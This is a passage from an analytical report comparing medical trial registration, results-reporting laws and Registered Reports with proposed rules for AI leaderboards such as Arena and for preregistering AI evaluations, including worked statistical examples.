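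Registration could have caused such a drop by preventing researchers from choosing their main result after seeing the data. Seven of the 30 earlier articles did not specify a primary outcome. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome, so about half could have looked successful if the researchers had been free to present that measure as the main result.

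Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations:

- **Tougher comparisons.** A new drug is less likely to beat an effective treatment than a placebo. But about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods, 60% before 2000 and 64% afterwards.
- **Industry influence.** Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials. This would be expected to produce more positive results, so it does not explain the drop.
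- **Fewer promising drugs.** The researchers thought this unlikely because nearly all the trials tested treatments that others had already studied.
- **Better routine care.** If ordinary treatment had improved, a new drug would have had less to add. The researchers could not rule this out.
- **More involvement by the funder.** The institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

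A change in what the trials measured explains little of the drop in the share showing a benefit. Later trials more often used deaths, heart attacks and similar events as the primary outcome, and these are harder to improve than blood pressure or the width of an artery. But even among trials with such events as the primary outcome, the share showing a benefit fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

Timing is a bigger problem for the registration explanation. Of the 25 later trials, 18 started before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov did not yet exist, so researchers could have registered them before publication but not before they began. Late registration can still fix the primary outcome before anyone knows the results, though it is weaker than a plan recorded at the start. Kaplan and Irvin say their study cannot show that registration caused the change.

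The earlier success rate may also have been unusually high. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 very large trials in many areas of medicine and found that only 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

#### P-values in registered and unregistered trials

In *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, Decker and Ottaviani (2023) analyzed 10,120 p-values for primary outcomes from 4,810 drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov. They counted a trial as preregistered only if its researchers had registered it by the start date. In the other trials, more results fell just on the significant side of the 5% threshold than a smooth distribution would produce. The preregistered trials had no such excess. Neither group had one for secondary outcomes, where researchers have less to gain from a significant result.

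Companies that register on time might be more careful in general, so Decker and Ottaviani ran caliper tests on the results close to the threshold and adjusted them for each trial's sponsor. The difference remained. A sponsor could still take more care over some of its trials than others, but this result is better evidence for preregistration than the change around 2000.

However, Decker and Ottaviani cite a 2015 study by Fang, Gordon and Humphreys that found no evidence that the journals' registration rule had reduced publication bias. They also cite work by Brodeur and colleagues on economics experiments, which found that preregistration alone made no difference but that studies with a complete analysis plan had fewer signs of selective reporting. A brief registry entry may therefore leave researchers too much freedom.

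#### What registration did for the newer antidepressants

The 2022 follow-up lists 15 negative trials of newer antidepressants. Eight are listed with a registry number, and journals published results from all eight. Of the seven listed without one, journals published results from only one. Registration may therefore help negative results get published, but the numbers are small. Five of the six unpublished trials also tested the same drug, vilazodone, so the pattern may largely reflect decisions about that drug.

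Publication did not guarantee accurate reporting. Two of the eight negative trials with registry numbers, both of desvenlafaxine, appeared only in one article, which pooled their patients and used a different method to handle dropouts. The abstract gave the significant pooled result, while the separate, non-significant results first appeared on the fifth page of the results section. When Turner and colleagues (2022) pooled the trials using the original method, the benefit was not significant (p = 0.27). A reader could find this problem only by comparing the article with the original plan.

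### Checking articles against the registrations

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals endorsed the CONSORT reporting checklist, which allows researchers to change outcomes if they declare and explain the change, so *COMPare* counted only undeclared changes as errors.

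Of 67 trials, 58 (87%) had errors that needed correcting. Researchers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without declaring them, about five per trial. The team sent a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. *The Lancet* published 16 of its 20, after an average of 150 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 of theirs.

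Goldacre and colleagues found that some editors disagreed with the standard their own journals had endorsed. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it used its own judgement to decide which outcomes to report. Another journal suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it did not affect the main results. The registry made the changes visible, but the journals could still leave the articles uncorrected.

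Many researchers still don't register their trials in advance. *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, a study by Cristea, Naudet and colleagues for the 2025 Peer Review Congress, examined a random sample of 130 trials published in 2024. Researchers had registered 69 of them (53%) in advance, allowing a few weeks' delay. The estimate for trials published between 2005 and 2017 was 21%, so advance registration has become much more common, although the two samples may not be fully comparable.

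Of the 69 registered trials, 24 (35%) had primary outcomes that differed substantially between the registry and the article. Another eight named their primary outcomes too vaguely in the registry or not at all in the article. That leaves 37 trials (28% of the whole sample) that researchers both registered on time and reported without a substantial change. Some journals were still not enforcing the editors' rule nearly 20 years after it took effect. Among the trials not registered in advance, Cristea and colleagues found 24 in journals whose instructions explicitly required advance registration or compliance with a standard that does.

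### Requiring researchers to post results

Researchers can post results directly in a registry without needing a journal to accept them. The 2007 law requires them to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome. In practice, the rule took effect for trials with results due from January 2018. It excludes many trials, including the earliest tests of drugs in people, and the Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* describes the covered trials as "a narrow subgroup".

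DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Researchers had posted results on time for 41% of the trials, and for 64% by the time of the check. Compliance was poor, but most results were available within a few years of the reporting law taking effect.

In April 2026, the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely covered by the law had no results in the registry. This is lower than the 36% missing in 2020, but the agency did not say which years its figure covered, and the two analyses may have selected trials differently. The figure also doesn't show how many of the posted results were late. On 30 March, the FDA had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily.

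Trial results can go missing without deliberate concealment. The FDA's commissioner accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results, but Wicks and Clissold (2026) wrote in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* that, in their experience as lawyers, the usual causes were missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who was responsible. Some of the original sponsors no longer existed. Missing results leave the record incomplete whatever the cause, but they bias it only if unfavourable results are more likely to be missing.

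#### Fines that nobody has had to pay

The law allows fines, now up to $15,107 a day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors*. A trial one year overdue could therefore cost its sponsor about $5.5 million. The FDA first sends a preliminary notice, then a formal one, and can impose a fine if the sponsor does not correct the problem within 30 days. Wicks and Clissold counted 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021.

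In mid-2026, the FDA's public list of formal notices, *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, still had eight entries and no fines. The agency sent letters to two more companies in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the FDA agreed to a campaign group's request to publish its preliminary notices but refused to start imposing fines, citing its discretion. European regulators have also begun to enforce their disclosure rules (GMJ News, 2026, *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules*).

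Public pressure may have made up for some of this weakness. The Bennett Institute's public website *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* names sponsors with overdue results and calculates the fines the government could have imposed. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), the group behind the petition, used the website's data to lobby 39 sponsors with poor records. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* reports that their average compliance rose. Sponsors with unusually poor records might have improved anyway, so the campaign may explain only part of the rise.

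Publication rates are higher for some trials that the FDA follows individually. When the FDA approves a drug, it can require the company to run further trials, or the company can agree to run them. In a 2026 study, 88% of these trials that had been completed had published results, according to RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*. The FDA knows about each of these trials from the start and continues to regulate the company selling the drug. However, the 88% figure excludes unfinished trials, and researchers published efficacy results more often than safety results.

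### Accepting studies before the results are known

Journals can still prefer positive results when trials are registered and their results must be posted. Registered Reports address this by having researchers submit their question and methods before collecting data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever it finds, provided the researchers follow the plan.

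*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis tested was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles but 44% of the Registered Reports. This is one of the largest differences associated with any of the remedies, but researchers chose the format themselves. They may have used it more often for hypotheses they doubted, and many of the Registered Reports repeated earlier studies, so some of the gap could reflect differences in the hypotheses tested.

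The evidence also comes from psychology, where Registered Reports are more common than in medicine. By late 2021, more than 300 journals in various fields offered them, but Turner and colleagues (2022) noted that few major medical journals had adopted them.

### A full list, a check and a penalty

The medical remedies worked best when someone had a full list of trials, compared it with the published results and could impose a penalty that mattered. AI testing only partly meets these conditions.

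The FDA's drug files list nearly all trials because companies submit their plans in advance and cannot get approval without the results. Arena's private log lists every test on its own site, including those of rejected variants, but the public cannot see it. No comparable list appears to exist for benchmarks that developers run on their own computers. These tests need no patients or ethics committee. Some take only a few hours, so a 21-day grace period like the one in the US law would let a developer see the results before deciding whether to register the test.

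Checking a leaderboard should be easier than checking medical trials. The COMPare team spent one to seven hours on each trial, partly because articles and registrations can describe the same outcome in different words. Arena measures every variant on the same scale, so its software could automatically count the private tests behind each release. Currently, only the operators can count these tests reliably.

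The most effective penalties in medicine have been refusals to approve a drug or publish a trial. A company that withholds trials from the FDA risks losing approval for its drug, and registration rose quickly once journals threatened to reject unregistered trials. The 2007 law allows large fines, but they are a weak threat because the FDA has failed to impose them. Arena could refuse to rank a developer's models, but after the Llama 4 Maverick case its operators instead criticised Meta publicly and ranked the downloadable version. They also sell services to the developers they rank, which gives them a financial reason to avoid harsher penalties. No journal or leaderboard operator can stop a developer from running a benchmark itself and announcing the score on its own website.

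## Setting leaderboard rules for private tests

A leaderboard operator decides what developers may test on its site, which results it publishes and which votes count. Some rules reduce the effect of luck on published scores. Others make competition fairer or ensure that the ranked model is the one people can use. An operator that confuses these aims may adopt a burdensome rule that leaves its main problem unsolved.

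### The case for private testing

In a 2025 introduction to the site, LMArena defended private testing as useful to developers and users. Developers can "experiment and learn about what to release publicly", and codenames keep their plans secret until launch. Users get to try new models early, and their votes influence which ones come out.

The company also wrote that about 70% of each month's prompts are new, so developers can't prepare a model for them, however many variants they test. This is a fair answer to the worry that developers will tune models to known questions, but it doesn't address the winner's curse, because chance also affects votes on new prompts.

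Singh and colleagues accept that there are "valid reasons" for private testing, including the need for anonymity before a release. They see no reasonable scientific justification for hiding the scores afterwards. They also object that heavy testers collect more user data than others from what began as an open community project.

These positions are largely compatible. A developer can get early feedback, keep its launch secret and pick its best variant even if the operator later publishes the rejected scores or ignores votes cast before release. If the operator publishes the scores, the developer loses only the lasting privacy of its failures. If the operator ignores the early votes, the developer loses only a rank on launch day.

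### Publishing scores or counts

If an operator publishes every variant's score and vote count, readers can use shrinkage to correct for much of the luck in the winning score, although the published score stays too high.

Publishing private test results would mainly harm developers. Rivals would learn what they had tried, and the press might report an abandoned variant as a failed product. The operator could reduce this harm by using neutral labels and delaying publication until the developer releases a model from the same family. It would also need to set a deadline, perhaps six months after the test, because otherwise a developer could keep a bad result private by never releasing anything under that name.

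Readers can probably handle several scores for one product. Between October 2025 and March 2026, Arena added five dated versions of Amazon's experimental Nova chat model to its text ranking, and four of Ernie 5.0, from the Chinese company Baidu. But a developer that accepts public scores for several versions of a model might still object to publishing scores for the versions it rejected.

Publishing only the number of variants tested reveals less about a developer's plans. If readers also know the votes per variant, they can estimate the most that luck is likely to have added on average, such as 22 points for 27 variants at 1,000 votes each, but they can't tell how much of that applies without the scores. The rule takes little work to apply because the operator can take the count from its own log. The rule must define which variants belong together, because a developer could otherwise divide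 them among several product names.

### Forbidding withdrawal and capping variants

A ban on withdrawing models achieves little by itself. Arena lets a developer withdraw an unreleased model at any time, but shares the score only after enough votes are in. A developer that withdraws early therefore hasn't seen the score, although it may have judged the model's answers itself. Under a ban, the developer could let the test finish and then drop the variant without announcing it.

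A ban on withdrawing models from testing matters mainly when every result must also be made public, and Singh and colleagues propose the two rules together. The drawback of the ban is that users may keep getting answers from a broken or unsafe model. An operator could allow withdrawal for such faults and record the reason and the votes so far.

Singh and colleagues also propose a published cap on private variants, for example three at a time per developer. If all variants are equally good and get 3,000 votes each, luck adds 5.4 points to the top score among three variants, compared with 12.7 among 27. When variants differ in quality, the cap also reduces real gains. With a true spread of 15 points, cutting the number of variants from 27 to three reduces the contribution of luck from 4.9 points to 2.1, but it reduces the real gain from 27.6 points to 11.7. The score would be about 3 points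 closer to the truth, but users would get a model about 16 points worse by the voters' standards.

Fairness and capacity are better reasons for a cap. A cap narrows the advantage of companies that can afford to build dozens of variants, and it leaves more battles for public models. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that near-copies can also shift the rankings of other models. But a cap on simultaneous tests doesn't limit the total, since a developer could still test 27 variants in nine batches of three.

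Developers can also evade a cap by using several accounts. The ImageNet image-recognition competition let entrants upload predictions twice a week to a server that held the correct answers. In June 2015, the organisers announced that a team from Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in less than six months, a period in which the limit would have allowed about 48.

Baidu's team had reported an error rate of 4.58%, ahead of Google's 4.82%. The test set had 100,000 images, so picking the best of 200 equally good versions would have lowered the error rate by about 0.18 percentage points on average, even if their errors were independent. This kind of selection probably doesn't account for the whole lead, but a team that used each result to improve the next version could have gained more. Baidu apologised, and the organisers asked it not to enter for a year. The organisers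 could detect the breach because they had a record of every submission, as Arena does for tests on its site.

### Labelling early scores or dropping early votes

An operator can add a "preliminary" label with almost no effort to warn readers without changing the score. Developers and reporters can easily leave the label out when they cite the score, especially at launch, when a model gets the most attention. The label's value also depends on when the operator removes it.

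In spring 2025, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. It had previously published scores once a model had 2,000 votes from the start of testing. Suppose a developer picked the best of 27 equally good variants after 2,000 votes each. The chosen variant's score would be about 15.5 points too high on average, and if the old votes still counted, about 7.8 points of that would remain when the label came off. A developer that tested exactly ten variants would get no label, even though its best score would be inflated by about 12 points on average.

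Dropping the pre-release votes removes this bias completely, but it delays when the operator can publish a precise score. With 1,000 new votes, the 95% interval is still about ±22 points. In the meantime, the operator could publish the private score separately, without a rank.

This rule doesn't equalise developers' chances, because testing many variants still brings a real gain. A developer could also get round the rule by releasing one version, waiting for its fresh score and releasing another under a new name. Each attempt would at least leave a public score if the operator kept the old entries.

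For an operator mainly concerned with the winner's curse, this is the best available rule. It preserves the benefits that LMArena claims for private testing, and it works even if nobody knows how many variants the developer tested.

### Matching the tested and released models

Dropping early votes won't help if the developer gives the leaderboard a different model from the one it gives customers. After the Llama 4 Maverick dispute, the operators said they were updating their policies so that "this confusion doesn't occur in the future" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

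Arena now lets a developer get a ranked score shortly before the official release if the model is available in the site's direct chat. The developer must publicly commit to a full release within two weeks and confirm in writing that the early and public models are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. The policy doesn't explicitly require this written confirmation from a developer that tests a model anonymously and then releases it in the usual way.

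A matching rule should cover the system prompt, settings and tools as well as the model's weights, and an operator should ask developers to confirm each of these. The system prompt is the instructions a model receives before the user's message, and changing it can produce quite different answers from the same weights. In April 2026, Arena's policy still let developers choose a system prompt for the version on the site, but the current text no longer mentions this option.

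Written confirmation that the public model matches the tested one is easy to get, but it relies on the developer's honesty. For open-weight models, an operator can compare digital fingerprints of the files. For other models, it can send the same prompts to the tested and public versions and compare the answers. It should use ordinary customer accounts to query the public version, because a developer might recognise the leaderboard's traffic and send it to a better model. Answers vary by chance, so the check needs many prompts. Developers also update their services often, and each update could require another check.

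### Limiting what developers learn from each test

On a fixed benchmark, the operator can also control how much information it returns. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed an algorithm that makes it harder for entrants to build lucky submissions from earlier scores. It works as follows, with scores given as percentages of correct answers:

1. The operator chooses a step size before the contest, such as one percentage point.
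2. It publishes the first submission's score, rounded to the nearest step.
3. It scores each later submission in private and compares the result with the entrant's current published score.
4. If the new score is higher by more than one step, the operator rounds it and publishes it.
5. Otherwise, the entrant sees the old score again.

Suppose an entrant's four submissions score 70.6%, 71.8%, 72.3% and 72.9%. With a step of one point, the entrant sees 71%, 71%, 72% and 72%. The entrant can't tell whether the second and fourth submissions are slightly better or slightly luckier than the ones before.

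This would stop most of the earlier attack with 101 files of random answers. The attacker needed to know which files scored below 50% to reverse their answers. Under the Ladder, the leaderboard returns a new score only if a file beats all the earlier ones, which would happen for about five of the 101 files even with a step size of zero.

Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable step size, the published score stays close to the true accuracy of the best submission so far, even if the entrant uses every earlier result to design the next attempt. For k submissions and n test questions, the worst-case error is of the order of

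$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

With 10,000 questions, raising the number of submissions from 27 to 2,700 increases this limit by only about 11%, while using ten times as many questions roughly halves it. The guarantee is therefore weak for a benchmark with a few hundred questions. Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step automatically from the variation in the scores.

The Ladder is less useful on Arena, where each variant gets new votes and there is no fixed set of answers to learn. Using it would deprive developers of the precise feedback that makes private testing valuable, and dropping pre-release votes already removes the advantage a variant gets from being chosen for a lucky score.

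There is also evidence that repeated testing often does little damage. Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied more than 100 contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. During a contest, entrants see their scores on one part of the test data. The final ranking uses another part, on which each final entry is scored once. The two scores were usually close, and they found little sign that entrants had fitted their models to the first part.

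A large number of tests does not necessarily mean a badly inflated score. A larger test set also leaves less room for luck. With 10,000 questions and 90% accuracy, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points, while the win rate after 1,000 Arena votes has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Kaggle also decides its winners on data that gave entrants no feedback during the contest, which is like ranking models on fresh votes. Entrants therefore have little reason to chase lucky scores on the data they can see, and less reason than developers on Arena.

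### Three sets of rules

The table compares the critics' recommendations with what the operators promised in spring 2025 and with Arena's policy in late October 2026.

| Issue | Singh and colleagues | Promises, spring 2025 | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private results | Publish every score permanently | No change | Sent privately to the developer; only available models are ranked |
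| Withdrawing a test | Forbid it | No change | Allowed for unreleased models, but not for public ones |
| Number of variants | A published limit, such as three at a time | State that all developers may test several | Several, subject to capacity; no limit or public count |
| Early scores | No separate recommendation | "Provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes, if more than ten models were tested | "Preliminary" after any anonymous test, until "enough" fresh votes |
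| Matching models | No separate recommendation | Update the policy after the Maverick case | Written confirmation for early releases; removal if the models differ |
| Retiring old models | Equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Mark retired models clearly | A public list, without equal shares |
| Choosing models for battles | Favour pairs whose order is most uncertain | No change; the best models appear more often | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |

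The operators kept most of their promises but did not adopt the critics' two main proposals, which were to publish private scores and limit variants. The label now covers more models than promised, because it no longer depends on testing more than ten variants. It is also vaguer, because the policy does not specify how many votes are required to remove it. In April 2026, the policy still stated that "all" developers could test several variants. The later version omits "all", which may be only a stylistic edit.

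Arena limits the total traffic that private models can receive. Every battle must include a public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. Private variants can therefore fill at most 40% of the places, counting two per battle. This limit protects public models as a group, but one developer could still use most of the private share.

Arena's changelog gives some evidence of how the operators apply these rules. They have renamed entries to identify versions more exactly, for instance changing "trinity-large" to "trinity-large-preview". As of 26 October 2026, the changelog lists no models removed for differing from the tested version and gives no counts of private variants. Arena records retired models separately on GitHub, so it may have removed such a model without listing it in the changelog.

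Arena's operators also dropped early votes when they recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores in July 2026. They gave no reason in the changelog. Some of the dropped votes were cast after Arena listed the model on 10 June, so this was not simply a correction for private testing.

Arena could improve its system without revealing any rejected score. Beside each new model, it could list the number of variants tested and the number of votes collected before and after release. Readers could then judge whether a score was still preliminary.

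### The operator's own interest

In 2024, LMSYS wrote that the project received only gifts of money, cloud credits and API credits, with "no strings attached". In September 2025, the company that grew out of it began selling evaluations to developers and other businesses. By June 2026, that service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October.

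Constantin notes that this income depends on how much customers use the service. If private tests of variants are part of what they pay for, a strict cap would reduce Arena's revenue. A rule to publish every score could also drive customers to a competitor with looser rules.

When LMArena launched the service, it promised to test all models by the same method, with no preferential treatment, and to keep the public ranking free of commercial influence. It also promised paying customers agreed delivery dates. These dates could conflict with equal access when capacity is short, because a developer with a guaranteed date has a stronger claim to the available battles than one without. This is not evidence that LMArena has changed a score or a rule to please a customer. The company also has a reason to protect its reputation, because developers are paying for a ranking that others trust.

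Medical journals have a similar conflict. Drug companies buy reprints of articles about their products and hand them out to doctors. Lundh and colleagues (2010) found in *Conflicts of Interest at Medical Journals* that reprints provided 41% of *The Lancet*'s income and 3% of the *BMJ*'s. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, wrote in *Medical Journals Are an Extension of the Marketing Arm of Pharmaceutical Companies* (2005) that an editor may have to choose between publishing a trial that will earn $100,000 from reprints and dismissing a colleague to balance the budget.

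Arena can charge for a test whatever the result, whereas a journal earns reprint money mainly from results that companies like. Arena therefore has more financial interest in allowing many tests than in making a particular model win, so outside oversight is most useful for the rules on private testing. Arena could disclose which ranked developers are customers and what share of its revenue the largest ones provide. It could also let an auditor it doesn't choose compare its private log with the published rankings.

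## Preregistering an AI evaluation

An operator such as Arena can set rules for tests on its own site, but not for benchmarks that developers run on their own computers. Preregistration can cover both kinds of test. A preregistered plan for an AI test needs more detail than the short registry entries that often left medical researchers room to change their main result.

### The procedure, step by step

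1. Write the claim in one sentence that names the models, the tasks and the comparison. "Our model is better at coding" can hardly fail, because the developer can usually find some coding test that its model wins.
2. Name the exact version of each model. Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name, so record the date of access too.
3. Give the number of variants and the rule for choosing among them. Include any that you have already tried.
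4. Copy in the full prompts, and list the settings, tools and testing software. Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, report that one model's MMLU score was about 30% lower with one testing program than with two others, because of tiny differences in prompt formatting.
5. Fix the number of attempts per task. A model that solves a task on 30% of attempts will solve it at least once in five independent attempts 83% of the time.
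6. Define the scoring. If another AI model will judge the answers, give its version and instructions.
7. Decide what to do with refusals, unreadable answers and crashes.
8. Set a stopping rule. If a tester checks for significance after each fifth of the data and stops at the first success, the risk of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%.
9. Set the decision threshold, meaning the result that would support the claim. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, this could be the score that triggers extra safeguards.
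10. Promise to publish the result by a certain date, whatever it is.
11. Time-stamp the plan in a place you don't control.
12. Run the test.
13. Report the result and every departure from the plan.

Websites such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) and AsPredicted provide time stamps for plans. A developer that wants to keep its plan secret until launch can instead publish a hash, a short code computed from the file. When the developer releases the plan, readers can check it against the hash, because any change to the file would change the code. A hash proves the date only if someone else received it at the time. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) froze its plan at 14:59 on 3 October 2026, recorded the hash and dated every later change.

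### A worked plan

Suppose a developer has three candidates for release and wants to claim that its new model beats a rival's at coding. An outside tester has agreed to write new tasks. The plan could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chosen variant will solve more of the tester's 1,000 new coding tasks than Rival 4. |
| Models | Variants A, B and C, identified by hashes of their files; the 1 November 2026 version of Rival 4. |
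| Variants | Three. The developer will run each on 500 tasks of its own and send the highest scorer to the tester. It has already tried eight earlier variants and 12 prompts on other tasks. |
| Prompts and tools | The attached prompt for every model; a code editor and a terminal; no internet; at most one hour per task. |
| Attempts | One per task. |
| Scoring | A task counts as solved if the code passes all the tester's hidden checks. |
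| Exclusions | None. Refusals and unreadable answers count as failures. After a server error, the tester retries once and then records a failure. |
| Stopping rule | The test ends after all 1,000 tasks. Nobody sees the totals before then. |
| Decision | If the 95% interval for the difference is entirely above zero, the claim holds. If it is entirely below, the rival is better. Otherwise the order is unresolved. |
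| Publication | All scores from both stages by 31 January 2027, even if the developer cancels the release. |

The number of tasks determines how small a lead the test can detect. If the two models get different results on a fifth of the tasks, the standard error of the lead is about 1.4 percentage points. The test then has an 81% chance of confirming a true lead of 4 points.

Now suppose A, B and C score 61.0%, 63.4% and 62.2% on the developer's own tasks, so B goes to the tester. On the new tasks, B solves 612 and the rival 590. B solves 110 tasks that the rival fails (w), and the rival solves 88 that B fails (l). With N tasks, the standard error is

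$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{w + l - (w-l)^2/N}}{N}$$

B leads the rival by 2.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 5.0, so it is unclear which model is better. Without a preregistered plan, the developer could have compared B's first-stage score of 63.4% with the rival's second-stage score of 59.0% and advertised a lead of 4.4 points.

Suppose also that server errors stopped the rival twice on each of six tasks. The plan counts these as failures, but the tester finds this unfair and runs the tasks again the next day, and the rival solves four. The tester should report this departure from the plan and give the result with and without the reruns. If all six tasks counted as failures, B's lead would be 2.6 points and the interval −0.2 to 5.4, so the conclusion stays the same.

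### How real studies report departures

*IatroBench* (2026), a study of omissions in language models' medical answers, includes a table comparing each preregistered test with the one the researchers ran. The table shows that the researchers added a system prompt that was not in the plan and skipped a planned check of the automatic scoring.

A plan can also change a study's conclusion. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) tested whether benchmarks of economically useful work measure a separate ability from other benchmarks. Using their planned rule, the researchers found a single common ability. An alternative analysis with three abilities did separate the economic benchmarks, but the researchers labelled it exploratory and reported the hypothesis as not supported.

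*Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) set a stricter rule than most. After the freeze, the researchers could make a change only if a trial run confirmed that it left the requests to the models, their order and the scoring identical. Any other change needed a new registration. They broke this rule when they waived a stopping condition, which the paper lists as an exception. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI studies, is less open about departures, because readers have to ask its authors for the record of smaller ones.

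### Choices peculiar to AI tests

Many of the choices in an AI test have no counterpart in a drug trial. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists them, from choosing the model to writing the final report. A tester can reword the prompt, change the examples in it, adjust how random the answers are (the "temperature") or give the model more memory, tools or time. After collecting the answers, the tester can decide how to read unclear ones and whether to retry after a refusal. Most of these choices are defensible individually, but a tester can try hundreds of combinations and report only one.

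Vaccaro demonstrated this with anchoring, the tendency to let an arbitrary number influence a later estimate. Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers to produce 2,430 versions of the same experiment. The models showed stronger anchoring than people do in some versions, no anchoring in others, and a reversed effect in others. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies that all showed the effect and called this a robustness check. The spread probably overstates the problem for a typical study, because each version used only one question and results averaged over all five would vary less.

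Vaccaro's preregistration template has a field where researchers record how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests and whether those results shaped the hypothesis. Researchers who plan a robustness check must list every model and prompt in advance and report them all.

### PREP-Eval

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, build preregistration into a plan for a whole evaluation project. The name stands for "Pre-registration and REporting Protocol for AI Evaluations", and there are six phases:

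1. **Goals and objectives.** The team states what the evaluation is for, what it will measure and what would count as success. It also checks its resources and risks.
2. **Evaluation design.** It compares possible methods, justifies its choice and specifies the analysis.
3. **Project plan.** It writes a timetable, asks for comments and registers the plan.
4. **Data collection.** It runs pilots, records any changes they lead to, and then runs the full test.
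5. **Data analysis.** It carries out the planned analysis, measures the uncertainty and examines unexpected results.
6. **Conclusions and review.** It draws conclusions, explains departures and adds the final report to the registration.

The structure comes mainly from CRISP-DM, a 1990s standard for data-mining projects in which each step has a documented output. The practice of planning before running anything comes from software testing, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, comes from cybersecurity. Registration comes from medicine, psychology and other experimental sciences. Teams can return to an earlier phase or begin a new cycle, as long as they keep the original plan on record.

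PREP-Eval should be most useful to small teams without an established procedure, a view Carro and colleagues share. There is little evidence yet that the protocol reduces selective reporting. Carro and colleagues give six worked examples, but five apply it to studies others had already finished, and the sixth is hypothetical.

### Running the test first and registering afterwards

Because AI tests are quick and cheap, a developer can run a benchmark many times, keep the version that worked, and then register that version as the plan. The time stamp would be genuine, and the report would match the plan.

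In a related objection, the economist John Horton and colleagues doubted that preregistration has any benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost increases the need for preregistration because it makes it easier to search for a favourable result. Reanalysing published medical studies is also cheap, and researchers now widely register those analyses. This is a good argument that AI tests need a safeguard, but it doesn't show that preregistration provides one. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to confirm that they haven't begun collecting data, which makes cheating riskier but doesn't prevent it.

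Carro and colleagues suggest making the plan public and inviting comments. If a reviewer requires even a small change, anyone who has already run the test secretly must run it again. But a second run costs little, and a small change may not alter a lucky result much.

### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) offers a better answer for some studies. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. To prevent this, researchers develop a procedure on current models and register it with a rule for which future models are eligible. They then run the procedure on the first eligible model released after registration. Researchers outside the company that builds the model can't know its answers when they register, so they can't choose a procedure because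 it gives the answers they want.

Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks where they knew the correct result. In the first, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or an AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the researchers assumed that AI wrote none of them. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day should have fewer calories about half the time.

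They ran 11 configurations with different prompts, settings and numbers of items per request. Some prompts were slanted towards a false finding. A configuration counted as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or favoured the second day at least 53% of the time. After testing 14 existing models, they registered the procedure on 25 March 2026 and later tested six newly released models.

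| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful hacks, all 20 models | 23 | 44 |
| Failed on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| Registered test: hacks of the last earlier model | 1 | 6 |
| Registered test: failed on the next model | 1 | 5 |

Only the first new model, Grok 4.20, counts as the registered test. The other five were exploratory follow-ups. Six failures out of seven is a promising result, but the sample is very small, and the 95% interval for the failure rate is roughly 49% to 97%.

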